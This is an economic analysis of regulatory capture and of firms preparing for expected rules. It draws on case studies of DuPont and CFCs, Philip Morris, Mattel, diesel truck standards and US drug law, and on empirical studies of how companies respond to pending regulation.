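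The other obstacle is public opinion, since few voters would support a law whose stated purpose was to protect a large company. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), suggested how companies get round this. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell illegal liquor when the shops are shut. The Baptists supply a respectable reason for the law, and the two groups need never meet. Yandle came to this view after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, when he saw that companies did not always oppose expensive rules and that some feared the reviewers would remove them.

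Taken together, the arithmetic and the politics suggest five conditions under which an incumbent is likely to support a strict rule:

1. Compliance has a large fixed cost, so it weighs more per unit on small firms.
2. The incumbent has already paid to comply, so the rule adds little to its costs.
3. It holds patents on the compliant technology, so rivals must pay it or find another method.
4. Some rivals can't comply, or can't do so in time.
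5. One national rule would replace many different ones.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the largest established producer of CFCs in the United States. The federal production quotas in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, which are based on 1986 output, give it about half of the American total for the main CFCs and give Allied-Signal, the next largest producer, a quarter. DuPont resisted regulation for a decade before it changed sides. It had no finished substitute for most uses, contrary to the short version of the story, in which it had one ready and wanted its competitors' product banned.

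In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for a United Nations agreement to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It said that alternatives could be available in volume in about five years if someone provided the incentives. DuPont was asking for a fairly relaxed limit. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 10. (This is James Maxwell, not the economist behind the model of forestalling.) A year later, governments signed a treaty in Montreal that required them to halve production over about a decade.

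Without the treaty, DuPont would probably still have faced regulation. Its environmental manager believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and the company preferred a weaker treaty that also bound its foreign competitors. The "own added cost" in the condition above should therefore be the cost of the rule minus the cost of the alternative. If the alternative is a harsher rule, the added cost is negative, and a firm can sincerely support regulation while trying to prevent a stricter version.

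DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes is unusually informative because the threat of regulation rose, fell and rose again. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, when Congress and the EPA were restricting CFCs in aerosol sprays. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules, and DuPont withdrew the funding. It revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty, and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

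This is good evidence on both timing and reversal, though imperfect because the science moved in the same direction as the politics. Official estimates of eventual ozone loss fell from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent in the early 1980s, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A company that cared only about the ozone layer might have acted the same way. But the substitutes were much more expensive to make, and DuPont's later chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote that they "could never hope to compete" while CFCs were on sale. Without a rule, the substitutes would have had hardly any customers, however worried DuPont's scientists were.

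A rule made the business in substitutes look attractive. CFCs had become a cheap bulk chemical whose inflation-adjusted price had not risen in more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer companies able to make them. Since refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, manufacturers would not buy much less of it at the higher price, so d would be low, as the strategy requires. DuPont told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when it decided to stop making CFCs. That same year, the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market" (by weight), according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

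In 1986, European producers feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and was keeping it secret. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents that mention any of 14 possible substitutes. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the treaty. Instead, there were few before 1987 and the number rose gradually afterwards. Compared with patents on other industrial chemicals, they rose by about 400 percent by one method and 135 percent by another. DuPont did hold some relevant patents, including one from 1980 on a process for making HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute. But its main advantages were a head start and a large research budget.

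Other large producers were in much the same position. ICI, the British chemical company, expected to open an HFC-134a plant only months after DuPont's. Maxwell and Briscoe count the big companies as joint winners and the small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers. Those countries wanted access to the new technology, but governments rejected compulsory licensing.

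The quotas divided the shrinking CFC output among American producers in proportion to their 1986 production, so nobody could use the transition to take DuPont's place in the old market. Congress taxed the windfall that CFC producers made from scarcity. DuPont did less well than it had hoped in the market for substitutes. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable CFC, learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning instead of waiting for a chemical substitute. By 1996, 90 percent of new household refrigerators in Germany used hydrocarbons, which Greenpeace had promoted. Chinese manufacturers eventually learned to make HFC-134a, and American producers' share of the US market fell from 76.6 percent in the first nine months of 2015 to 68.5 percent in the same months of 2016, according to USITC, the federal commission that investigates unfair imports. The rule hindered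 small producers for years, but it couldn't stop customers from switching to alternatives.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes smoked in the United States when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco in 2009. The company had been asking for FDA regulation since about 2000, when most of the industry opposed it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the bill, which makes this one of the clearest examples of the alliance Yandle described.

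Philip Morris opened a $350 million research centre in Virginia in 2007, and it could afford the scientific work that the FDA would require before allowing a new product. Its most useful asset was probably Marlboro, the country's best-known cigarette. The 2009 Tobacco Control Act restricts advertising, which smaller brands need more than Marlboro does. It also lets products that were on the market on 15 February 2007 stay there, while later ones need the agency's clearance. This exemption protected every established brand, but Marlboro had the most sales to protect.

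R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest companies, fought the bill, which opponents called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Both sued over the marketing restrictions within months after it passed, but Philip Morris did not join them.

Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly after the law passed, and several years later it still had about half of the market. It may have expected to lose market share without the law, in which case keeping it was a success, but a steady share is weak evidence that the law hurt its competitors. The fees that companies pay the FDA to cover the cost of regulating them also don't favor large firms. They are proportional to market share, so a small firm pays no more per cigarette.

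### Mattel and the toy-testing law

In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys made in China, some because of lead paint and others because they had small magnets that children could swallow. Its chief executive apologised to Congress, and the toy industry's trade association called for compulsory federal testing. In 2008 Congress passed a law that set strict limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have them tested by an approved laboratory.

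Mattel tightened its own checks in August 2007, a year before the law. The recalls are enough to explain this, but the tighter checks meant that the company had already paid for much of what the law would require by the time Congress acted. Mattel also owned laboratories, and the law allowed a manufacturer to use its own if the regulator was satisfied that they were protected from company pressure. The regulator approved several of Mattel's in 2009.

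Small toymakers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance and argued that a company making a few hundred wooden trains could not recover the cost of testing from so few sales. Many had never had a recall, and they complained that they were paying for a multinational's failures. In 2011 Congress excused very small producers from some of the outside testing, though their toys still had to meet the safety limits.

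Mattel's worldwide sales were about $5.9 billion in 2008 and $6.3 billion in 2011. We can't tell from these figures whether the law moved customers from small toymakers to Mattel, because there was a recession in between. The fixed cost fell most heavily on firms such as makers of wooden trains, which were hardly Mattel's main competitors. Their exit would have done little to raise the price of a Barbie, so Mattel probably didn't profit from the law that way. Restoring parents' confidence in toys was worth far more to Mattel than losing these competitors.

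### A level playing field

All three companies could give an innocent explanation for their support. A firm that has paid for safety doesn't want to lose sales to firms that haven't. People accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of having a less innocent motive, and the argument persists because either motive would lead a firm to ask for a binding rule on everybody.

DuPont had a grievance of this kind. When the United States restricted CFC aerosols in the 1970s, European governments didn't, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result. DuPont's support for the 1987 treaty depended on assurances that European companies would gain no advantage. Hoechst, the largest German producer, is a clearer example because it promised in April 1989 to stop making CFCs by 1995 and then urged its government to seek the same cuts across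 Europe. CFCs were about 0.5 percent of its sales, so it can't have been motivated largely by the hope of dominating that market, although it did plan to sell substitutes.

Opposing an exemption doesn't show whether an incumbent wants fair competition or wants to harm its rival. In the earlier example, suppose the incumbent already spends its 60 on safety and the rival spends nothing. The rival can then charge 0.6 less per unit, and an exemption would preserve that advantage. A fair-minded incumbent and a predatory one would both oppose the exemption, but they should disagree about a rule scaled to sales. Such a rule would cost the rival 12 a year, or 0.6 a unit, which removes the unfair advantage completely. An incumbent that insists on the flat 60, which would cost the rival 3 a unit, wants a cost advantage of its own.

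An established firm sometimes has a good reason to want small firms held to the same safety rules. A crash test costs the same however many cars a manufacturer sells, so it is more expensive per car for a small firm, but a small firm's product can injure people just as badly. If the established firm is worried only about safety, though, it should welcome ways to make the same test cheaper for small firms, such as shared laboratories or public funding. It should also be willing to license its safety technology on reasonable terms.

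A second kind of evidence is how the firm responds to rules that would hurt it. After DuPont committed to CFC substitutes, it encouraged the EPA in 1991 to phase out CFCs faster. But when environmental groups proposed banning many of the HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical that anything else would work in time. It had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. DuPont may have been right about the alternatives, but its views on how urgently the ozone layer needed protection matched its commercial interests fairly closely.

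The level-playing-field argument also requires a competitor that is winning customers with a cheaper, less safe product. DuPont could point to its European competitors after the aerosol ban. Philip Morris had no comparable complaint, because its rivals were not undercutting Marlboro by selling more dangerous cigarettes. The advantages of an established brand, or a wish for predictable rules after years of lawsuits, better explain its support for regulation.

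## What do studies of many firms and industries find?

DuPont paid for research on CFC substitutes when regulation looked likely and stopped when it looked less likely. We can't tell from one company how common this is, or how much spending an expected rule usually brings forward, so economists have studied data on many companies. Most of this work concerns pollution, probably because governments have long collected figures on emissions and the equipment that reduces them.

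### Factories before the 1990 clean-air law

Congress debated a new clean-air law for roughly a decade before passing the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990, but passage became likely only towards the end of the 1980s. Lee and Alm, in *The Clean Air Act Amendments and Firm Investment in Pollution Abatement Equipment*, asked whether manufacturers bought more equipment to control air pollution as the law became likelier. They used a government survey to work out how much the average firm in each of 62 industries invested in the three years up to the law (1988 to 1990) and the four years after it.

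Nobody recorded how likely managers thought the law was to pass, so Lee and Alm used two indicators from the House subcommittee that handled the bill. One was its members' voting record on environmental bills, which the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, scores from 0 to 100. The other was the number of hearings the subcommittee held each year, which the researchers expected to fall as members reached agreement. They then estimated how investment varied with each indicator, controlling for a firm's existing equipment, its costs and prices, and lasting differences between industries.

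A one-point rise in the voting score was associated with about $90,000 more investment per firm, which is large compared with the pre-law average of $122,000. One fewer hearing was associated with about $8,700 more investment. Inspections and fines had no statistically clear effect before the law. After the law, 10 percent more inspections were associated with 13 to 15 percent more investment, both among heavy polluters such as paper and chemical companies and in other industries. The estimate for all industries together is similar but too imprecise to be significant. A 10 percent increase in fines was associated with less than half a percent more investment.

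Manufacturers before 1990 appear to have responded to the law they expected rather than to enforcement of the existing law. But each sign has only one value a year for the whole country, so the result rests on three data points. The voting score went from 55.9 to 57.6 to 58.0, and the number of hearings went from 0 to 5 to 1. Any other national change over those years could have produced the same pattern. Hearings are also an odd sign of agreement, because the subcommittee held none in 1988, before that year's elections improved the law's prospects.

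The coefficients are also too large to take literally. They imply that investment would have roughly quadrupled between 1988 and 1990 if nothing else had changed, yet average investment was only 29 percent higher after the law than before it. When Lee and Alm repeated the analysis without converting the figures to logarithms, the effect of the voting score was barely significant and that of hearings was not significant.

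Comparing industries should be more informative, since the law would cost heavy polluters the most. For each point of the voting score, investment rose by $106,000 among heavy polluters and $84,000 in other industries. But the two increases were close as a proportion of normal spending, and the gap is well within the margin of error. The study's timing test gives weak support to the idea that firms invest before the regulation they expect, and its comparison of industries gives hardly any.

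### Climate rules after Paris

A better test needs a threat of regulation that rises and then falls, and climate policy came close to providing one. In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to limit greenhouse gases, and in June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the agreement. Ramadorai and Zeni (2023), in *Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement*, compared companies' beliefs about future climate rules with changes in their emissions.

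The data on companies' beliefs come from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that sends companies a questionnaire every year. Companies say how likely a new climate rule is, how much it would affect them and when they expect it. Ramadorai and Zeni combined these answers into one number, giving less weight to rules expected further in the future. They had data on 446 North American companies from 2011 to 2017. Most were very large, and in 2017 the companies' combined emissions equalled more than a quarter of the US total. The researchers separated companies that had reported a target for cutting emissions from those that had not.

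Between 2011 and 2015 both groups came to expect less from climate rules, and their emissions grew. The companies with targets began to expect more in 2015, and the others in 2016. Both groups cut their emissions sharply in the year to 2017, and the companies with targets cut more. After Trump's announcement, all of them lowered their expectations and expected regulation a median of two years later than before. Their emissions cuts shrank. The companies with targets again reacted more strongly than the others.

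This is the best evidence on reversal in any of these studies, and it is fairly good evidence on timing. It also provides some evidence on exposure, because the companies with targets emitted more for their size and moved further in both directions. But the Paris agreement came at the same time for every company, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that changed emissions across North America in 2017, such as the price of gas relative to coal, would also affect these averages. Companies answer the questionnaire voluntarily, and nobody audits their answers. Among companies without targets, beliefs about regulation followed the oil price, which raises doubts about how much those answers had to do with regulation. The cuts also grew again in 2019, although the United States was still withdrawing from the agreement.

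Regulation may not have been the only motive either. Ramadorai and Zeni first modelled a company that cared only about a future carbon tax. The modelled company adjusted gradually, because changing equipment quickly is expensive, whereas the real companies swung abruptly. The model fitted much better when they assumed that polluting hurts a company's reputation more when its competitors are cutting emissions, and that the companies with targets move first, anticipating how the others will respond. They estimated the reputational gain from a cut at about $15 a tonne each year, compared with a single tax of roughly $120 a tonne at the end of the period. These gains add up over several years, so reputation could account for a good part of the response.

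Ramadorai and Zeni estimated the $15 by fitting a model, not by observing lost customers or investors, and they accept that other mechanisms might also fit. They tested the model on later data. With its parameters set using only the years up to 2017, it correctly predicted that emissions cuts would shrink after Trump's announcement, and shrink more at companies with targets. Because the prediction took companies' newly stated beliefs as an input, its success shows that beliefs and emissions kept moving together after the threat of regulation receded, but not which of the two motives was stronger.

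### Thousands of pending proposals

Both of those studies follow a single prominent threat. Chang and colleagues instead looked at everything US federal agencies were proposing. They used software to sort about 43,000 proposals into 100 topics and measured how much each company talked about the same topics in its quarterly calls with investors. They counted a company as highly exposed if it talked a lot about topics with many pending proposals. They compared each company with itself over time from 2008 to 2021, adjusting for industry trends and the burden of rules already in force.

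The table gives their estimates for an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure typically varies.

| Outcome | Change, as a percentage of the company's assets |
|---|---|
| Cost of goods sold | +0.31 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | +0.10 |
| Net income | −0.11 |
| Capital investment | −0.09 |
| Capital investment, counting only proposals unusual for the agency | −0.29 |
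| Capital investment, counting only proposals typical of the agency | No clear change |

Companies in the sample invested around 2.3 percent of their assets, so a fall of 0.29 percentage points is about an eighth of normal investment. The researchers judged a proposal unusual if its mix of topics was unlike that of the agency's other proposals. Companies probably find such proposals harder to interpret and have more to gain by waiting to see what the agency decides.

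Costs rose mainly in response to proposals that were likely to become final, judging by the record of similar ones. Proposals with below-median odds had no clear effect, which fits the idea that firms act early only once a rule is likely enough. Cost increases were also 30 to 78 percent smaller at companies above the median size for their industry. A large company with a compliance department can handle several more proposals without hiring anyone, so fixed costs may put small firms at a disadvantage before any rule takes effect.

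The findings on lobbying are less settled. In the abstract of an earlier version, Chang and colleagues reported that exposed companies spent more on lobbying. In the June 2024 draft, more exposed companies were as likely to lobby as less exposed ones, but those that lobbied spent about $98,000 a year less. The researchers suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a company has many proposals to influence. That may be right, but the change between versions is a reason not to rely on either result.

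None of these outcomes measures safety. The higher costs may have been for lawyers or raw materials. Capital investment includes new factories as well as protective equipment, so a chemical company that postponed building a plant would look the same as one that postponed buying leak detectors. The proposals also range from fishing rules to income tax. Companies' exposure to the proposals isn't random, either. A company in trouble might have rising costs and also talk more about subjects its regulators are working on, and the statistical controls may not remove all of that effect. The study is good evidence that companies react to rules before they are final and hold back investment when a proposal is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show whether their products became safer in the meantime.

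### Rushing to buy the old trucks

In 2001 the EPA finalised an emissions standard that cut the soot limit for heavy diesel trucks by 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. Truck operators had about six years' notice and knew exactly what the standard required. They could avoid it completely by buying a truck with an older engine before the deadline.

How much truck operators stood to gain by buying early depended on whose forecast they believed. The EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to the cost of running it over its lifetime, or $7,830 in all. Industry analysts and manufacturers expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. If a truck costs $100,000 and the operator borrows at 8 percent, buying a year early costs $8,000 in interest, ignoring wear. An operator who trusted the EPA's figures would therefore gain by buying up to almost a year early, and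 one who expected a $10,000 surcharge would gain by buying up to 15 months early.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins looked for the rush in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from national output, the oil price, the season and the year, then compared actual sales with the prediction around the date of the standard. Operators bought 4,452 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before the standard and 5,226 fewer in the seven months after. Sales averaged 14,367 a month, so the increase was about 31 percent of average sales and the decrease about 36 percent.

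In total, operators bought about 31,000 extra trucks before the standard and 37,000 fewer after it. The two numbers should be equal if operators only changed when they bought, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. The drop may be slightly larger because the higher price deterred some buyers.

The size of the rush is much less certain than its existence. Estimates of the spike range from 2,248 to 7,376 trucks a month, depending on whether the researchers used a window of four, five, six, seven or eight months. The oil price was also changing quickly at the time, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the expected regulation.

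Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins say that the standard took effect in July 2007, but the trade press suggests that it applied from January. Truckinginfo, an industry news site, reported an estimate that dealers and manufacturers still had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 trucks with older engines at the end of 2006. If the standard did apply from January, some of the measured spike came from selling off that stock, and part of the rush happened too early for the study to count. NADA, an American association of vehicle dealers, cites a survey that put the total at 104,077 extra trucks, more than three times the academic estimate. The association was arguing that such standards disrupt the market, so it had a reason to prefer a high number.

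ERM (2022), a consultancy, reached a different conclusion, finding no sign that employment in truck manufacturing rose and then fell around four engine standards, including this one. But factories can build up stock or change working hours without hiring, so employment can stay steady even when sales swing widely. ERM also used cars and light trucks as a comparison, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected because sales of light vehicles respond differently to the oil price and the economy. Kenny Vieth, a truck-market analyst, told Truckinginfo that sales figures plainly show spikes before several of the standards. The increase in truck production that Lam and Bausell found before an earlier standard also supports the idea of a rush, though they think operators may have been guarding against other uncertainties as well as the higher price.

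A rush to buy trucks before a new standard could raise or lower pollution. The extra trucks stay on the road for years with engines that don't meet the standard. But in Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, having more trucks also lowers the price of carrying freight, so operators retire their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. The two researchers suggest in a research brief that regulators could avoid the rush by phasing in a standard or rewarding companies that comply early.

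### Joining a programme to avoid inspections

Companies also take voluntary steps in the hope of better treatment under rules that already exist. The main example is 33/50, the voluntary programme on toxic releases. In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to help cut releases of seventeen chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Nobody could enforce their pledges. The agency said joining would not affect how strictly it policed a company.

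Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether that was true. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and estimated which ones joined, how much they released, how often inspectors visited them and how often the government took action against them. They found evidence that companies joined because they expected less scrutiny, that those that joined did receive less, and that the programme reduced pollution. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members. They may have wanted to forestall stricter rules, but this result is ambiguous in the same way as Maxwell and colleagues' test of toxic releases.

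Some of the national figures suggest that the programme was not the main cause of the cuts. Between 1990 and 1996, participants reduced their releases of the seventeen chemicals by 59 percent, but non-participants also reduced theirs by 43 percent. Releases of other reported chemicals fell by only 25 percent. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from something that affected the seventeen chemicals in both groups. An international treaty was phasing out two of the seventeen, but those two made up less than 15 percent of the releases.

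A rise in fines after the 1990 law may explain why Innes and Sam's findings appear to conflict with those of Lee and Alm, who found that inspections had no clear effect on investment before that law. Average fines per firm more than quadrupled, from $349 to $1,520, so companies had more reason to avoid inspections by the time the voluntary programme began. A researcher who saw only that companies were cutting releases before they were required to might easily have attributed the cuts to a law the companies expected.

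### Why do companies prepare for some rules and rush ahead of others?

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because the companies faced different kinds of rule.

| Setting | Was a rule likely? | Did companies know what it would require? | Would it cover existing products or plants? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 clean-air law | Increasingly, after 1988 | The subjects, but not how strict it would be | Yes, far more than earlier laws | Probably bought equipment early |
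| Climate rules after Paris | More likely, then less | Few details | A carbon tax would | Cut emissions more, then less |
| Federal proposals on subjects unusual for the agency | It varied | Hard to predict | It varied | Postponed capital investment |
| 2007 truck standard | Certain | Exactly | No | Bought old models early |

In the debate before 1990, politicians mostly agreed on which kinds of pollution to reduce but argued about how much, such as whether to cut sulphur dioxide by 6 million tons or 10 million. A manufacturer could expect equipment that reduced its emissions to be useful either way. Similarly, lower emissions would save a company money under almost any carbon tax. Companies could therefore prepare without knowing the details of a rule, as long as they chose steps that would fit most versions of it. Committing to a particular technology was riskier. Late in the clean-air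 negotiations, for example, senators dropped a requirement for scrubbers and let companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide instead.

Companies had less information about proposals on unfamiliar subjects, and they invested less while they waited. Other companies, or the same ones at other times, spent more on overheads when a proposal was likely to pass. This roughly fits the prediction that companies start with flexible work and buy specialised equipment last, although the accounts don't show how much of the extra spending went on flexible preparation.

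The evidence that companies wait or rush is stronger than the evidence that they prepare. The truck study observed purchases directly, and the study of federal proposals covers thousands of companies. Of the studies that support early preparation, one has only three years of data and another relies on unaudited questionnaires. Dorsey's study of coal plants is better evidence than either, because the plants' chances of falling under a rule changed by different amounts during a court challenge.

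The truck standard was more certain and more precise than the 1990 law, but this did not lead operators to prepare sooner, because they knew exactly what to avoid and how long they had. A truck bought before the deadline could stay on the road with its old engine for the rest of its working life. Manufacturers could not escape the 1990 law by building early. Older laws had largely exempted existing factories from the strictest pollution controls, but the 1990 law required permits for existing sources as well as new ones, so any equipment a manufacturer bought in advance had to be the kind that the law would accept.

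## Did drug makers improve testing before the law required it?

Drug companies mostly did not prove that their medicines worked until the law required it. Some large companies tested for strength and purity before they had to, but they had customers and reputations to protect, and there is little sign that they tested more as a law approached. Congress tightened American drug law at least five times between 1902 and 2007, with very different amounts of warning.

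| Law | Main new duty | First serious warning | What helped it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | A federal licence to sell vaccines and antitoxins across state lines | Deaths in 1901 | Contaminated products had killed more than two dozen children |
| 1906 | Honest labels on food and drugs | Bills from about 1890 | Magazine exposés and *The Jungle*, a novel about meat-packing |
| 1938 | Evidence that a new drug is safe, before sale | Bills from 1933, but without this duty | A liquid medicine killed more than 100 people |
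| 1962 | Proof from controlled trials that a drug works | Senate hearings from December 1959 | Thalidomide |
| 2007 | Registration of most trials and publication of many results | A bill in October 2004 | Scandals over unpublished trial results |

### Vaccines and antitoxins before 1902

The 1902 law covered biologics, which are medicines made from living things, such as smallpox vaccine and the horse serum that doctors gave for diphtheria. An 1898 article, *Manufacture of Anti-Diphtheritic Serum*, describes how Parke-Davis, a large Detroit manufacturer, was already testing its serum. A vet checked the horses, staff measured the serum's strength on guinea pigs, and the company sealed the serum in sterile glass bulbs and dated every package. An admiring visitor wrote the article, but the procedures it describes are specific. Parke-Davis was probably not preparing for the law, because the deaths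 that led to it did not happen until 1901.

The company's reputation is a better explanation. In December 1901, after several people had died of tetanus following vaccination, Parke-Davis wrote to a medical journal to deny that its vaccine was involved in any of the deaths. In the letter, printed as *Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus* (1902), the company said it wanted no doctor or pharmacist to "labor under the false impression" that its products had ever killed anyone. A manufacturer has good reason to test its vaccine even without a law, because contaminated vaccine can kill within weeks and newspapers can find out who made it.

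Commercial manufacturers also wanted the law. They hoped a federal licence would serve as a stamp of approval, drive out substandard producers and discourage state and city health departments from making their own vaccines. The first three licences went to Parke-Davis, Mulford and Alexander, all well-known firms, according to *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States*. The government had issued 13 licences by 1903, and some licensed firms later dropped off the list for failing to meet the requirements.

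The licence was worth less than it might have been, because the Public Health Service could not refuse one to a product that didn't work (Coleman, 2016, *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*). Officials therefore interpreted the law narrowly, so that fewer worthless drugs would carry the government's approval.

In 1904 newspapers accused the antitoxin makers of forming a trust and raising prices. Two Detroit firms, Parke-Davis and Frederick Stearns, denied it in letters printed as *The Alleged Serum Trust* (1904). Both had cut the price of 1,000 units of concentrated serum from $2.25 to $2.00. But Parke-Davis's price list shows that it had also stopped selling a weaker serum at $1.50, so its cheapest 1,000 units now cost a third more. New York City had recently stopped selling its surplus serum to Chicago, which removed a cheap public competitor. The city's mayor and health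 commissioner made that decision, so the higher price is poor evidence that the federal law had weakened competition.

### Who wanted the 1906 law?

Congress considered food and drug bills for more than fifteen years before it passed one. During that time, food companies such as Heinz, Swift and the National Biscuit Company built brands that shoppers associated with quality. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, treat this as a response to customers who could no longer tell what was in their food. Patent medicines were remedies sold directly to the public, often containing alcohol or opiates. Their makers had the most to lose from honest labels and lobbied against the bills, as did the newspapers that depended on their advertising.

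Large food manufacturers and wholesalers wanted a single federal law because state laws differed. One Chicago wholesaler complained to the Senate that complying "requires a lawyer for each State". Other producers hoped to burden a competitor. Distillers of straight whiskey, for example, supported labelling rules that would have made the cheaper blended whiskeys look impure.

Law and Libecap checked these accounts against two Senate votes, a 1903 vote on whether to consider a bill and a 1906 vote on the bill that became law. They estimated how senators' votes varied with the industries in their states.

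| Feature of the senator's state | Change in the chance of a yes vote, 1903 | Change in 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar more of patent medicine made per resident | −14 points | −4 points, not significant |
| Makes straight whiskey | +42 points | +39 points |
| Has large food manufacturers | +4 points, not significant | +20 points, not significant |

The votes support the story about whiskey, but not clearly the one about large food companies. They also suggest that patent-medicine makers lost much of their influence after the magazine *Collier's* exposed their products in late 1905. Membership dues paid to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group, had no clear effect in 1903 but a strong one in 1906.

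Few of the businesses that supported the law got what they had hoped for. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who first enforced it, favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but his successors did not. The law was also fairly lenient on patent-medicine makers, because a 1912 amendment required the government to prove that a false claim was deliberate fraud.

### Five years of bills before 1938

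In 1933 the Roosevelt administration began working with Congress to replace the 1906 law. The bills made little progress until 1937. That year S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that the product killed 105 people.

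Massengill had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was toxic. A new drug law had been on its way for four years, but the bills before 1937 did not require anyone to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that duty because of the deaths. Even a company that had prepared carefully for the pending bills would have worked mainly on its labels and advertising, so Massengill's failure is very little evidence of whether companies prepare for rules they expect. It does show that fear of lawsuits and scandal, which had apparently been enough for Parke-Davis, was not enough for every company.

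### The hearings of 1959 and the law of 1962

From 1938, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. If the drug was for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat, the FDA also expected proof that it worked, because it considered a useless drug unsafe if patients took it instead of an effective one.

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He was mainly interested in high prices and long patents, and he did not introduce his bill, which included a requirement to prove effectiveness, until April 1961. In response, the companies' trade association hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to tell "the drug industry story" and looked for allies among doctors who disliked government interference, according to Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform*. By early 1962 the bill was, in Tobbell's words,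 "all but dead". A company that expected the bill to fail could therefore reasonably have put off expensive trials that spring.

Within months, thalidomide made a stricter testing law more likely. William S. Merrell, an American company, applied in September 1960 to sell the drug as a sedative, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because there was too little clinical evidence. The law at the time let companies start testing on people without telling the government, and Merrell distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients, including some pregnant women, while its application was pending. The drug caused severely shortened limbs in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and the FDA identified 17 American cases.

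Congress passed the new law in October 1962. It required companies to prove with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked, and to clear their plans with the FDA before testing a drug on people. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so doctors can tell the drug's effect from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### Did a third of the older drugs really fail?

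The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of these were still on sale. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of experts reviewed the companies' evidence for about 3,400 of them, covering 16,000 approved uses. Only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. After years of further studies and court cases, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

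This is strong evidence that the ordinary motives for testing had not worked. For 24 years companies had reputations to protect and doctors to convince, and they still sold a large number of drugs that did nothing useful. The same motives can work better for purity, as they did in Parke-Davis's vaccine business, because a contaminated vaccine produces obvious victims. A patient who takes a useless pill may get better anyway or may die of the original disease, and nobody blames the manufacturer in either case.

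The review is much weaker evidence about how companies respond to an expected law. Less than an eighth of the 24 years fell between the start of the hearings and the new law. If companies brought out drugs at a steady rate and 38 percent of those from before the hearings were useless, the overall figure would still be about a third even if every later drug had worked. Many drugs approved in 1960 and 1961 had also finished testing before the hearings started. To tell whether companies responded early, we would need the failure rate for each year of approval.

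The one-third figure also doesn't measure how many companies had tested their drugs properly. The panels relied on what the companies submitted, so a drug that worked could fail because nobody had run a good trial. Other drugs must have passed on evidence that their makers collected only because the law demanded it, since the review began four years after the law passed and the FDA went on considering new data into the 1980s. The share of drugs that had good evidence before 1962 could therefore be well below two-thirds.

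According to the FDA's history, "many companies" set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time after 1962, which implies that others already had them. Merck and Eli Lilly were well placed to run trials, since both had built networks of academic consultants by the early 1940s, and Lilly had run a research ward in an Indianapolis hospital since 1926. But the ward's existence doesn't show that Lilly ran controlled trials there. Without a count of trials by company and year, we can't say whether the firms with the most to fear from the law tested more.

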